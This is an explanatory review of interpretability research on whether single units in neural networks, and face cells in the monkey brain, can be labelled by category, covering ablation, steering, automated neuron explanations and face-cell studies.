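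These results support the use of single units more than the exclusivity claim. Even if 200 units account for the choice of a verb, each may respond to quite different things in other sentences. The same applies to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a study of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by Tigges and colleagues. They found that short descriptions of the model's units could predict strong activations, but this is little evidence about the weaker ones.

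## Whether the network uses a unit as its name says

To test whether a network uses a unit as its name suggests, researchers must change the unit's activation, not just record it, and see whether the network's output changes as they would expect from the name. Neuroscientists use similar reasoning when they study brain damage or stimulate the brain electrically.

### What excites a unit and what the unit does

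A label can describe the inputs that activate a unit or the unit's effect on the output, and both descriptions can be correct yet different. Suppose unit 41 responds only to faces, and its only non-zero outgoing weight is 0.5, to the "bow tie" output. If a face gives the unit an activation of 6, it adds 3 to the "bow tie" score, which multiplies the odds of "bow tie" against any other answer by *e*³, or about 20. "Face detector" is then a correct label for the unit's inputs, but a label for its effect would be "bow tie".

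*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a feature an "output feature" if its effect on a language model's output is easy to describe. One such feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example of a feature whose inputs and outputs both need describing. It responds to text about business and competition, and it makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

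Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs. The first kind came from top-activating texts in the usual way. For the second, a language model described the words that the feature promotes, which the researchers found either from the weights or by amplifying the feature and seeing which words became more likely. They then tested each label in two ways:

- **Inputs:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation.
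- **Outputs:** The researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote some text, and did the same with two random features. Another model then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Each kind of label did better on its own test, often by a wide margin. This was also true of 2,560 single units in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Even with the best labels, the judging model chose correctly on the output test only about 45% to 50% of the time for units and features in the same type of layer.

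The researchers also read both labels for 100 sparse autoencoder features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output label was broader than the input label or described a complementary aspect of the feature.

Some features seem mainly to respond to a concept in the input, and others mainly to affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a sparse autoencoder feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". When they amplified it moderately, the model did not write about anything primary, and when they amplified it further, the model repeated the word "school". Another feature responded to words unrelated to hair, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Features that mainly responded to the input were more common in early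 layers, features that mainly affected the output were more common in late layers, and few features scored highly on both.

Choosing features by their effects also made it easier to control the model's writing. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest effects on the output, the average number of words per text related to the intended concept rose from about 0.5 to at least 1.1. Keeping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Arad and colleagues did not test single units, but the result suggests that a label based on top-activating inputs is a poor guide to what changing a unit will do.

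### Switching units off and on

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) distinguishes four ways of replacing a unit's activation.

| Method | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a separate set of inputs |
| Resampling | Its activation for a different input |
| Patching | Its activation for an input chosen for the purpose |

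Researchers can also amplify a unit, a method often called steering. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for some behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. Both results apply only to the kinds of input tested.

Ablation can miss a unit's role if other units do the same job. Suppose units 41 and 43 both respond with 6 to faces and 0 to everything else, and a later unit adds their activations and subtracts 3. A face gives 6 + 6 − 3 = 9. Without unit 41, it gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the later unit still detects the face. Ablating only unit 43 has the same result. Each unit seems unnecessary when ablated alone, but ablating both stops the later unit from responding to faces.

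*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this kind of redundancy in an image classifier. Some units mattered for most categories, some for only a few, and some for none. Because of such redundancy, *Many Are My Names* (2026) amplifies each feature it studies in a language model, in both the positive and negative directions, instead of ablating it.

An intervention can also give a unit an activation that the later layers never received in training. Suppose a unit's activation is 16 for faces and 10 for everything else, and a later unit subtracts this activation from 10 and applies a ReLU, so its own activation is zero for every picture. Setting the first unit to zero gives the later unit an activation of 10. This could disrupt the classifier even if it had never used the first unit to recognise faces. Mean ablation would avoid the problem here. If a tenth of the pictures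 showed faces, it would set the first unit to 10.6, and the later unit would stay at zero.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that, in a network trained on small photographs, setting channels to their mean activations did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many channels are inactive for most images and strongly active for a few, so the mean may be a value they rarely take. Amplifying a unit can cause similar problems. A convincing test therefore needs a comparison, such as ablating the same number of randomly chosen units or checking that unrelated outputs stay the same.

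### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They labelled the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer with a version of Network Dissection in which a trained model, instead of people, marks where objects appear. This method labelled one channel "airplane", although the network had no such category. With a suitable threshold, the channel could distinguish ImageNet's images of airplanes from its images of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

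The researchers set each channel to zero in turn, without retraining the network, to see which channels the classifier used for ski resorts. They ranked the channels by how much removing each one hurt performance on training images, then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new images. The table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, and how often it chose the right scene out of all 365. Random guessing would score 50% on the first test, as would a network that never answered "ski resort".

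| Channels removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four channels with names related to snow, mountains, houses and trees cut the network's advantage over guessing by more than half, from 31.4 percentage points to 14.0. The other scenes showed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important channels for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

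These results are strong evidence that the classifier depends on a few channels for each scene. They are weaker evidence that it uses those channels to detect the concepts they are named after, because the researchers chose the channels by how much removing them hurt performance and looked at the names afterwards. Names such as "tree" and "house" would seem reasonable for many outdoor scenes.

A stricter test would use the labels to predict the damage. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar test on five copies of AlexNet, each trained from a different random start. For each channel in the fifth layer, they scored its overlap with each of about 1,200 concepts. They used three of the networks to learn which scene suffers most when a channel with given scores is ablated. On the other two networks, the prediction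 was right for 39% of channels, compared with about 0.3% for a random choice among 365 scenes. What a channel responds to can therefore be used to infer a good deal about what the network uses it for. However, the prediction used all of a channel's scores, not just the highest one, which determines its name.

Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of churches. In this network, a label such as "tree" means a unit tends to be active where a tree will appear. The units cannot detect anything in the picture, because they are active before it exists.

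The researchers first chose channels by name, taking the 20 in one layer that best matched trees, and then switched them off. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The channels help to produce trees, but other parts of the network must do so too, since almost half of the tree area remained.

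The researchers then switched on 20 door channels at various places in the pictures. Doors readily appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The name "door" describes what these channels contribute, but whether a door appears depends on the surroundings. Both experiments changed 20 channels at once, so neither shows that any single channel is a tree or door unit.

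### Why highly selective units can seem unimportant

Morcos and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with the ski resort results. In three classifiers, they calculated each unit's selectivity index for the category that activated it most. They then ablated the units one at a time and measured the effect on the network's overall performance.

Ablating selective units should do the most damage if a network relies mainly on them. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units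 might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the two sets of results are compatible. They ablated a channel that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 scene categories, so these two losses reduce it by only (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points.

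For the same reason, an unselective unit can seem more important than a selective one. If ablating a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two scenes, overall accuracy falls by 40/365 = 0.11 points. If ablating an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 1 point on each of 100 scenes, overall accuracy falls by 100/365 = 0.27 points. But the selective unit is far more important for recognising its two scenes.

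Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective channel from AlexNet tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected scene more. For more than half of the channels in the fifth layer, the worst loss was over 10 points. Removing one channel that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points.

Reporting only the worst of 365 results exaggerates the damage, because some results will be poor by chance. The researchers therefore also ablated random mixtures of channels. These had less effect on the worst-affected scene than single channels did, so chance alone does not explain the result. They also removed several channels in succession, choosing those that most damaged the result for a given scene. Removing five channels lowered that result by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40,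 while removing random channels had a negligible effect.

The type of selectivity also matters. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the categories that the network had to name, whereas a bed is only part of some scenes. Suppose a classifier has ten categories, four of which are furry animals, and a perfect fur detector responds with 6 to those four and 0 to the rest. Its mean response is 6 for its top category and (3 × 6) / 9 = 2 for the others, so its selectivity index is only (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5, even though it responds to nothing but fur. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to units selective for such features.

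How much a network relies on single channels also depends on its training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, turning off a random half of the fifth-layer channels at each step. Ablating any one of these channels then did much less damage, and far fewer of them matched a concept. Overall accuracy was 2 points lower. The network had apparently learned to spread information about each scene across many channels.

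### Making networks more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit, but not whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing selectivity during training. Instead of reducing only the network's errors, training reduced the quantity

errors − α × mean selectivity index

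Training favours selective units when α is positive and discourages them when it is negative. The table gives results for a network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, with 20 training runs for each setting.

| α | Mean selectivity index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with normal training |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | Higher than normal | About 25% |

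Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by 2 points. Accuracy fell below the normal level only when mean selectivity was less than about a third of its usual value. But even the smallest increase in selectivity made the network significantly worse. When the researchers reduced selectivity almost to zero in a second network, trained on the ten-category photographs, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that networks with lower selectivity performed better on corrupted images.

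Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity had just moved from single units to mixtures of units. The most selective mixtures they could find also became less selective as the pressure against selectivity increased, so it had not simply moved. However, the mixtures hardly became less selective in the last two convolutional layers, which are the most likely to contain units for whole objects.

The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with much less selective units, but a normally trained network may still use the selective units it has. The normal AlexNet used its bed channel to recognise bedrooms, even if a different training method could have produced an equally accurate network without one. The experiment also measured selectivity for whole categories, so it provides little evidence about units for beds, snow or fur.

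### Explanations of language-model units

GPT-4 had written explanations for 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Huang and colleagues tested whether these explanations predict what the units do, starting with 300 of the explanations that had scored best in the study that produced them. On average, only 64% of the inputs that fitted an explanation activated the unit, and half of the inputs that activated the unit fitted the explanation.

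They then used patching to test the units' effects. Suppose a unit represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the researchers replace its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer "2001" instead of "2024". They used similar tasks with numbers, verb tenses and capital cities that the model could already do.

For each task, Huang and colleagues patched the units whose explanations best matched the relevant concept. For comparison, they also patched random units and units whose actual activations closely followed the concept. On most tasks, the units chosen by their explanations had no more effect than random ones. Units chosen by explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but the units chosen by their activations had much larger effects on every task.

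The model did contain units that affected its answers, so the explanations were evidently a poor way to find them. This may be partly because the same explanation can fit units with different roles. Huang and colleagues point out that a unit in an early layer might detect a number, while one in a later layer compares two numbers. Even the better selection method needed hundreds of units to produce most of the effect, and the researchers found no task in which patching a single unit changed the answer as expected.

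Arora and colleagues later found such a unit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using their 50 questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The unit's automatic description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. The description covers the unit's inputs but not its effect, which is to help the model name a capital. This is good evidence that a single unit can have an important and understandable role, but the unit is not typical, because the researchers chose it for its high estimated influence.

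The researchers also tested named groups of units on the Dallas question. Changing the groups for "capital", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" changed the model's top answer, but changing the group for "state" did not. They had chosen these units by hand for their meaningful descriptions. *ADAG* (2026) automated the grouping and naming, then set each group to zero. With no group set to zero, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

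| Name of the group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | "Texas" becomes the top answer, with 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Not southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

These changes fit the names, including the slight rise for a group that normally works against the answer. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own, possibly because the model does not use them for this question or because other units can replace them.

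*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) looked for units that matter for particular tasks in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers switched off different groups of units. A negative number means the model improved.

| Units switched off | Answering questions about images | Reading text in images | Writing captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
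| Specific to answering questions | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Specific to reading text | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

The text-reading units affected only their own task, while the question-answering units also had smaller effects on the others. The random group is a useful but inexact comparison, because the researchers matched its size to a group of units shared between tasks. Each group's name identifies only the task the group matters for, not what any of its units detects.

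Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found that changing what a model represents does not necessarily change what it writes. They gave several language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and looked for units that responded selectively to one of five traits, such as extraversion. They then raised the activations of the units for one trait and lowered those for another.

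To see whether the intervention changed the model's internal representation, Harada and Hamada used a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the trait from the activations in one layer. For some traits, the intervention made the probe choose the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The effect on the model's own answers was weaker. Even with 30% of the units in a layer or in the whole model changed, the model named the intended trait only about 50% of the time in the best cases, and it sometimes switched to a third trait instead. The units carried information about the traits, but the model's answers also depended on much else.

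## Face cells in the monkey brain

Neurophysiologists have tested the category claim for decades on face cells, brain cells that respond more to faces than to the other objects tested. Charles Gross's laboratory discovered them in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region that handles the late stages of object recognition. The cells responded more to faces than to hands or to faces without eyes. Later studies found that they also respond moderately to clocks and round fruit. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, point out that these responses left the claim largely unsettled. As long as faces produced the strongest responses, a cell's weaker response to a clock could be explained by the clock's slight resemblance to a face.

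### Face patches and the cutoff for a face cell

Face cells cluster in millimetre-wide face patches. Researchers find these patches by scanning a monkey's brain while the monkey looks at faces and other objects, and then insert electrodes where activity rises more for faces. The most relevant patches here are the posterior lateral (PL), middle lateral (ML) and anterior medial (AM) patches, which visual signals reach roughly in that order. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), electrically stimulating face-selective areas distorts the perception of faces but not of other objects. This is good evidence for the use claim about groups of cells, but not about any single cell.

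Estimates of the proportion of face cells in a patch vary widely. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) describe the middle face patch as consisting almost entirely of face cells. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues classed only 54.5% of 310 ML cells as face cells. They attribute the difference to their newer probes, which picked up many neighbouring cells, including some that barely responded to pictures, and often extended beyond the patch.

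The cutoff also varies. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* required a response to faces at least twice as strong as the response to bodies and fruit, which corresponds to a selectivity index of one third. Bardon and colleagues required an index above 0.5, which corresponds to more than three times the response. Shi and colleagues used *d*′, which takes the spread of the responses into account, and accepted cells with a value of at least 0.2. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, required a *d*′ above 1. If a cell's responses to faces and to objects follow bell curves of equal width, a random face excites the cell more than a random object does 56% of the time at a *d*′ of 0.2 and 76% of the time at a *d*′ of 1.

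### A cell as a direction in a space of features

The leading account of what these cells do contains no categories at all. It describes each picture as a list of numbers, **f**, one for each visual feature, and each cell as another list, **c**, called its preferred axis. The cell's response is

*r* = **c** · **f**

This is the same weighted sum that a network unit calculates, with the features as inputs and the axis as weights. The response grows as a picture moves through feature space in the direction of the axis.

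A hypothetical cell has the axis (1, 1) in a space of two features, such as roundness and the strength of dark spots on a pale surface.

| Picture | Features | Response | Selectivity index for faces against this object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (3, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | |
| Clock | (2, 2.5) | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | (6 − 4.5) / (6 + 4.5) = 0.14 |
| Chair | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | (6 − 1) / (6 + 1) = 0.71 |

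Under the 0.5 cutoff, a researcher who compares faces with chairs will call this a face cell, but one who compares faces with clocks will not, even though it is the same cell. With equal numbers of clocks and chairs, the mean response to objects is 2.75 and the index is 0.37, which is above the one-third cutoff but below the 0.5 cutoff.

The model also predicts that something other than a face could excite the cell more than a face does. A picture with the features (5, 4) would give a response of 9, whatever it showed. Pictures at (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1) all give a response of 6, because they differ only in a direction at right angles to the cell's axis, so the cell's response cannot be used to tell them apart.

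*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) tested this last prediction on some AM cells that looked like possible grandmother cells because they respond to only a few individuals, whichever way the head is turned. One explanation was that each cell stores an example of a particular face and responds less the more a new face differs from it. Its response should then fall in every direction away from the stored face. If the cell has a preferred axis instead, its response should stay level as a face changes at right angles to that axis.

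Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs of faces and reduced the variation among them to 50 numbers. Half describe shape, such as the width of the face, and half describe appearance once the shape has been standardised, such as skin tone. They used these numbers to generate 2,000 realistic faces, which they showed to two monkeys while recording from 205 cells. Each cell's response rose steadily along one direction in the space defined by the 50 numbers, called the cell's axis, and stayed nearly level at right angles to it. For some cells, they calculated the axis during the recording and immediately generated new faces based on it. Faces that looked very different but had the same position along the axis produced nearly identical responses.

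The axis model also predicted responses better than the stored-example model. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, the axis model explained 57% of the variance in the responses of 32 cells to 100 faces left out of the fitting, and the stored-example model explained 42%. No model could have explained more than about 71%, because the cells' responses varied from trial to trial.

The apparent grandmother cells turned out to have very steep responses at one end of their axes. Few faces lie far enough along the axis to excite such a cell, but those few can look quite unlike each other because they may differ in any of the 49 directions, out of 50, that the cell ignores. Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) quotes Tsao as saying that this "completely overturns" the idea that single face cells code specific identities. Identity can instead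 be read from the population of cells. Using all 205 cells, Chang and Tsao correctly identified which of 40 faces a monkey had seen in about 75% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance.

All 2,000 pictures were faces, so the experiment showed how face cells distinguish one face from another and left open whether the same axis also governs responses to clocks and chairs. If it does, researchers should be able to predict a cell's preference for faces without showing it any. In the example above, suppose the axis is unknown, (*a*, *b*), and the researcher has only the responses to the chair and the clock:

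0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 1

2*a* + 2.5*b* = 4.5

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which predicts a response of 3 + 3 = 6 to the face.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, recorded the responses of cells in and around the face patches to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from deep networks trained on objects in general could account for this link, but colour, simple properties of shape and features from networks trained to classify faces could not. Vinken and colleagues conclude that a direction in a space of all objects describes these cells better than the name of the category that excites them most.

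### Strong responses without a face

Bardon and colleagues looked for pictures that excite face cells as much as faces do without being faces. Such pictures are possible under the axis model but not under the category claim. The researchers could not use activation maximization, because nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a brain cell's response. They used XDream, a program that works by trial and error. An image generator produces a set of pictures, starting from noise, and the monkey views them while an electrode records the cell. The program keeps the pictures that produced the most firing, combines and varies them, and shows the monkey the new set.

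The evolved pictures excited face cells as strongly as photographs of faces did. Measured relative to its resting rate, one ML cell's response was 26 spikes a second to human faces, 18 to monkey faces and −4 to other objects. Its response to the last generation of evolved pictures was 64 spikes a second.

The main analysis used 39 pictures evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that did not prefer faces. Bardon and colleagues showed them to people online in six experiments, and in two of these they asked participants directly about faces.

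| Pictures | People who said there was a face | Mean "faceness" rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Photographs of faces, redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row controls for the generator's style, which is not photorealistic and could by itself have made people miss faces. People still recognised most real faces after the generator had redrawn them, so style does not explain the whole result. Style matters more for the ratings. Redrawing alone lowered the ratings of real faces by 1.8 points, out of the 3.3 points that separate the original faces from the pictures evolved for face cells.

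In another experiment, people described each picture in one word. For the pictures evolved for face cells, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, and only 4% of answers were "face". The "monkey" answers make this weaker evidence against the category claim, since the cells belonged to monkeys and a monkey has a face. The final experiment resolves most of this objection, because people gave photographs of monkey faces an average rating of at least 3 out of 5, almost twice that of the evolved pictures. When people had to click on "the mouth", they also agreed much less about where it was in the evolved pictures than in real or redrawn faces.

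A monkey might still see a face where people do not, and Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests, such as the one-word descriptions, are not feasible with monkeys. They also accept that a population of cells could represent the category of faces even if its members respond to features. But the pictures are the best available counterexamples to the claim that a single cell represents the category. In most of the experiments, the pictures were slightly more face-like than those evolved for other cells, which is expected if face cells respond to features common in faces.

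A cell that responds to such features should tend to fire more for pictures that look more like faces, and Bardon and colleagues found that face cells did. Across ordinary pictures, ranging from human faces to jack-o'-lanterns and furniture, the correlation between a face cell's firing and people's ratings of how much the pictures looked like faces averaged 0.44, which corresponds to about 19% of the variance. The evolved pictures were an exception, with low ratings but some of the highest firing rates.

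Sharma and colleagues recorded how cells in eight monkeys responded to illusory faces, such as a face in an electrical socket or a slice of toast, which look like faces but lack the parts of one. They recorded from 208 sites in the central part of the inferior temporal cortex and 163 in the anterior part, and each site picked up several neighbouring cells. Face-selective sites responded more to illusory faces than to ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. The more selective a site was for real faces, the more selective it tended to be for illusory ones (a correlation of 0.70 in the central part and 0.61 in the anterior part).

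The sites did not respond most to the pictures in which people saw a face most easily, which counts against treating them as face detectors that make the same mistakes as people. For 200 illusory faces that people had rated from 0 to 10, the ratings explained about 0% of the variance in the responses of face-selective sites in the central part and about 2% in the anterior part. Combining all the sites in a region to predict the ratings raised the figures only to 2.5% and 6.7%. Noise in the recordings and ratings does not explain these low figures, because about 61% and 78% of the variance could have been explained despite the noise.

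The choice of pictures partly explains the gap between 19% and 2%. Bardon and colleagues included real faces, and the difference between those and everything else is enough to produce a correlation. Sharma and colleagues, whose 200 pictures were all objects, also compared the ten illusory faces that people rated least face-like with the ten ordinary objects they rated most face-like. Both groups were rated equally, at about 3 out of 10, but the face-selective sites responded slightly more to the illusory faces.

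To find out what the sites were responding to, the researchers cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them. People then had much more trouble seeing a face, but the sites still responded more strongly to the illusory faces than to the ordinary objects. When the researchers showed the quarters separately, most of this difference came from those containing the "eyes", which on their own are knobs, holes or other parts of an object. The researchers could predict the difference from the sites' responses to quite different objects, as in the study by Vinken and colleagues.

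The arrangement of parts does affect face cells' responses in some situations. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cells responded less to real faces that were upside down or cut into many small pieces. Monkeys also look at illusory faces much as they look at real ones, moving their gaze between the "eyes" and the "mouth". Their perception may therefore be closer to ours than the activity at these sites is.

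### Faces behind hats and boxes

The evidence so far favours the view that these cells respond to visual features rather than to the category "face". But Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that ML cells respond even when something covers the face completely, if the rest of the picture shows where the face must be. A cell that responded only to the features of a face would not respond to such a picture, because those features are hidden.

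Experimenters usually test a cell with one isolated object at a time. Arcaro and colleagues instead showed two monkeys large photographs of people and animals in natural scenes. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed spot while each photograph appeared in many positions, so that each part of the scene in turn fell on the small region of the visual field to which the cells respond. This mapped the parts of the picture that excited the cells, which in ordinary photographs were the faces.

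In other photographs an object hid the face, or the person was wearing a mask, a basket or a paper bag. The cells still responded more to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the picture. This difference emerged later than it did for visible faces, at 119 milliseconds after the picture appeared instead of 92 in one monkey, and at 139 instead of 97 in the other.

The researchers then edited pictures so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body in place of the head and once elsewhere. The cells responded more to the object above the body. Adding a body made no difference when a face was visible, which suggests that the body matters only when the evidence for a face is unclear. When Arcaro and colleagues rotated headless bodies to eight angles, the strongest responses generally followed the place where the head would have been, so the body's position in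 the visual field does not explain the effect. The cells also responded to the feet, especially when the body was upside down.

The responses to covered faces support the category claim, because a person with a paper bag over their head still has a face even though none of its features are visible. But cells also responded to a box on top of a body and to a pair of feet, which counts against the claim because no face is there. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that the cells have learned what usually appears together, since monkeys nearly always see faces attached to bodies. The recordings came from only two monkeys, and in PL the effects of masks and swapped objects were not statistically significant.

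If context can excite the cell, then "face features" is an incomplete label for it, just as "face" is.

### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

All of these studies averaged each response over 100 milliseconds or more. Shi and colleagues divided the response into much shorter periods and found that what a face cell responds to changes partway through.

They wanted to settle a disagreement about how specialised face cells are. Some researchers held that the brain first decides whether a picture shows a face and, if so, processes it with machinery used only for faces. People tell facial features apart much better when the features belong to a whole, upright face, which supports this view. Others, such as Vinken and colleagues, held that face cells treat every object in the same way. The axis model provides a way to test this. If face cells treat all objects alike, a cell should have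 the same axis whether one calculates it from responses to faces or to other objects.

Shi and colleagues recorded from ML and AM in three monkeys. The main set of pictures contained 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, and each picture appeared for 150 milliseconds. They passed the pictures through AlexNet and reduced the activations of its first fully connected layer to 60 features. For every cell, they calculated one axis from the faces and another from the objects.

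Averaged over the whole response, a cell's face axis and object axis had almost nothing in common. Neither axis explained any of the variance in the cell's responses to the other category. The object axes nearly all pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so more face-like objects excited the cells more. The face axes pointed in many directions.

The researchers then recalculated the axes for successive 20-millisecond periods. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis pointed the same way as the object axis. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed across the whole population in less than 20 milliseconds. In the two main dimensions of the object space, 62% of the ML cells clearly reversed direction, so that the faces that had excited them most now excited them least. In AM the figure was 57%, and the change came slightly later. At the same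 time, the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces. One cell began to respond to a combination of features including eye spacing, chin shape and complexion. When the picture showed any other object, the population kept its original axes.

A made-up cell with three features shows how this affects a label. The first two are roundness and dark spots, as before, and the third is how much wider than average the gap between the eyes is. At first, the cell's response is the sum of the first two features. After the switch, it is 12 minus the sum of the first two, plus twice the third.

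| Picture | Features | Early response | Late response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | (3, 3, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Face B | (4, 4, 0) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Face C | (3, 3, 1) | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Naming the cell after its strongest early response gives a description of face B, such as "round face with dark features", whereas the late response, which is weakest for face B, gives "wide-set eyes". Each description is correct for a few dozen milliseconds. The cell's average responses to faces A and B are the same, although its responses to them differ in both periods. "Face cell" remains true as a response claim, but it doesn't specify which of the two functions the cell is performing, and no single axis covers both.

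The early code seems suited to detecting faces and the late one to telling them apart. Shi and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the faces the monkeys had seen, using one decoder trained on the early responses and another trained on the late responses, with recordings of equal length. With only a few cells, the early responses identified faces better, probably because they encode the few features along which faces vary most. With more cells, the late responses did better. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other, which is strong evidence that the same firing rate means something different before and after the switch.

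Both sides of the old disagreement were therefore partly right. The general code that Vinken and colleagues described fits the early response to faces and the whole response to other objects. The specialised code appears only later in the response, and only if the picture shows a face. The Transmitter quotes Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist not involved in the study, as saying that the two theories "were looking at the same thing" at different times. The results also limit Chang and Tsao's single axis, which predicted responses to faces well, but from firing averaged over both codes.

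The switch may come closer to satisfying the category claim than any cell's firing rate does. Shi and colleagues compared the 100 objects that excited the cells most with the 100 faces that excited them least. The objects produced responses 1.29 times as strong on average, yet only the faces triggered a switch. Some partly hidden or otherwise degraded faces also triggered it despite weak responses. The researchers could also score a single picture by how much the population's activity pattern changed between about 70 and 110 milliseconds. Human and monkey faces scored high, dog faces varied, and illusory faces had a weaker effect. If anything in these recordings marks a picture as a face, it is a change in activity across many cells, which a label on one cell cannot express.

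### Doubts about the switch

The main analysis used only 151 of the 563 cells recorded in ML in one monkey: those that responded to the pictures, preferred faces at least slightly, and had responses that the axis model could predict for both faces and objects. This selection is reasonable for a study of axes, but it means that the figure of 62% is not a share of all the cells in the patch. The researchers found similar changes in the other monkeys and with features from a different network. The change was also visible in the raw responses, without the axis model.

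The face and object axes might also differ for purely statistical reasons, because an axis calculated from faces may not extend to pictures as different as chairs. Shi and colleagues tested this by applying the same analysis to the 126 most face-selective units in the AlexNet layer that had supplied the features. Each of these units has a single axis by construction, and their face and object axes were correlated, as expected. Further checks ruled out cell fatigue and late responses to weaker pictures as explanations.

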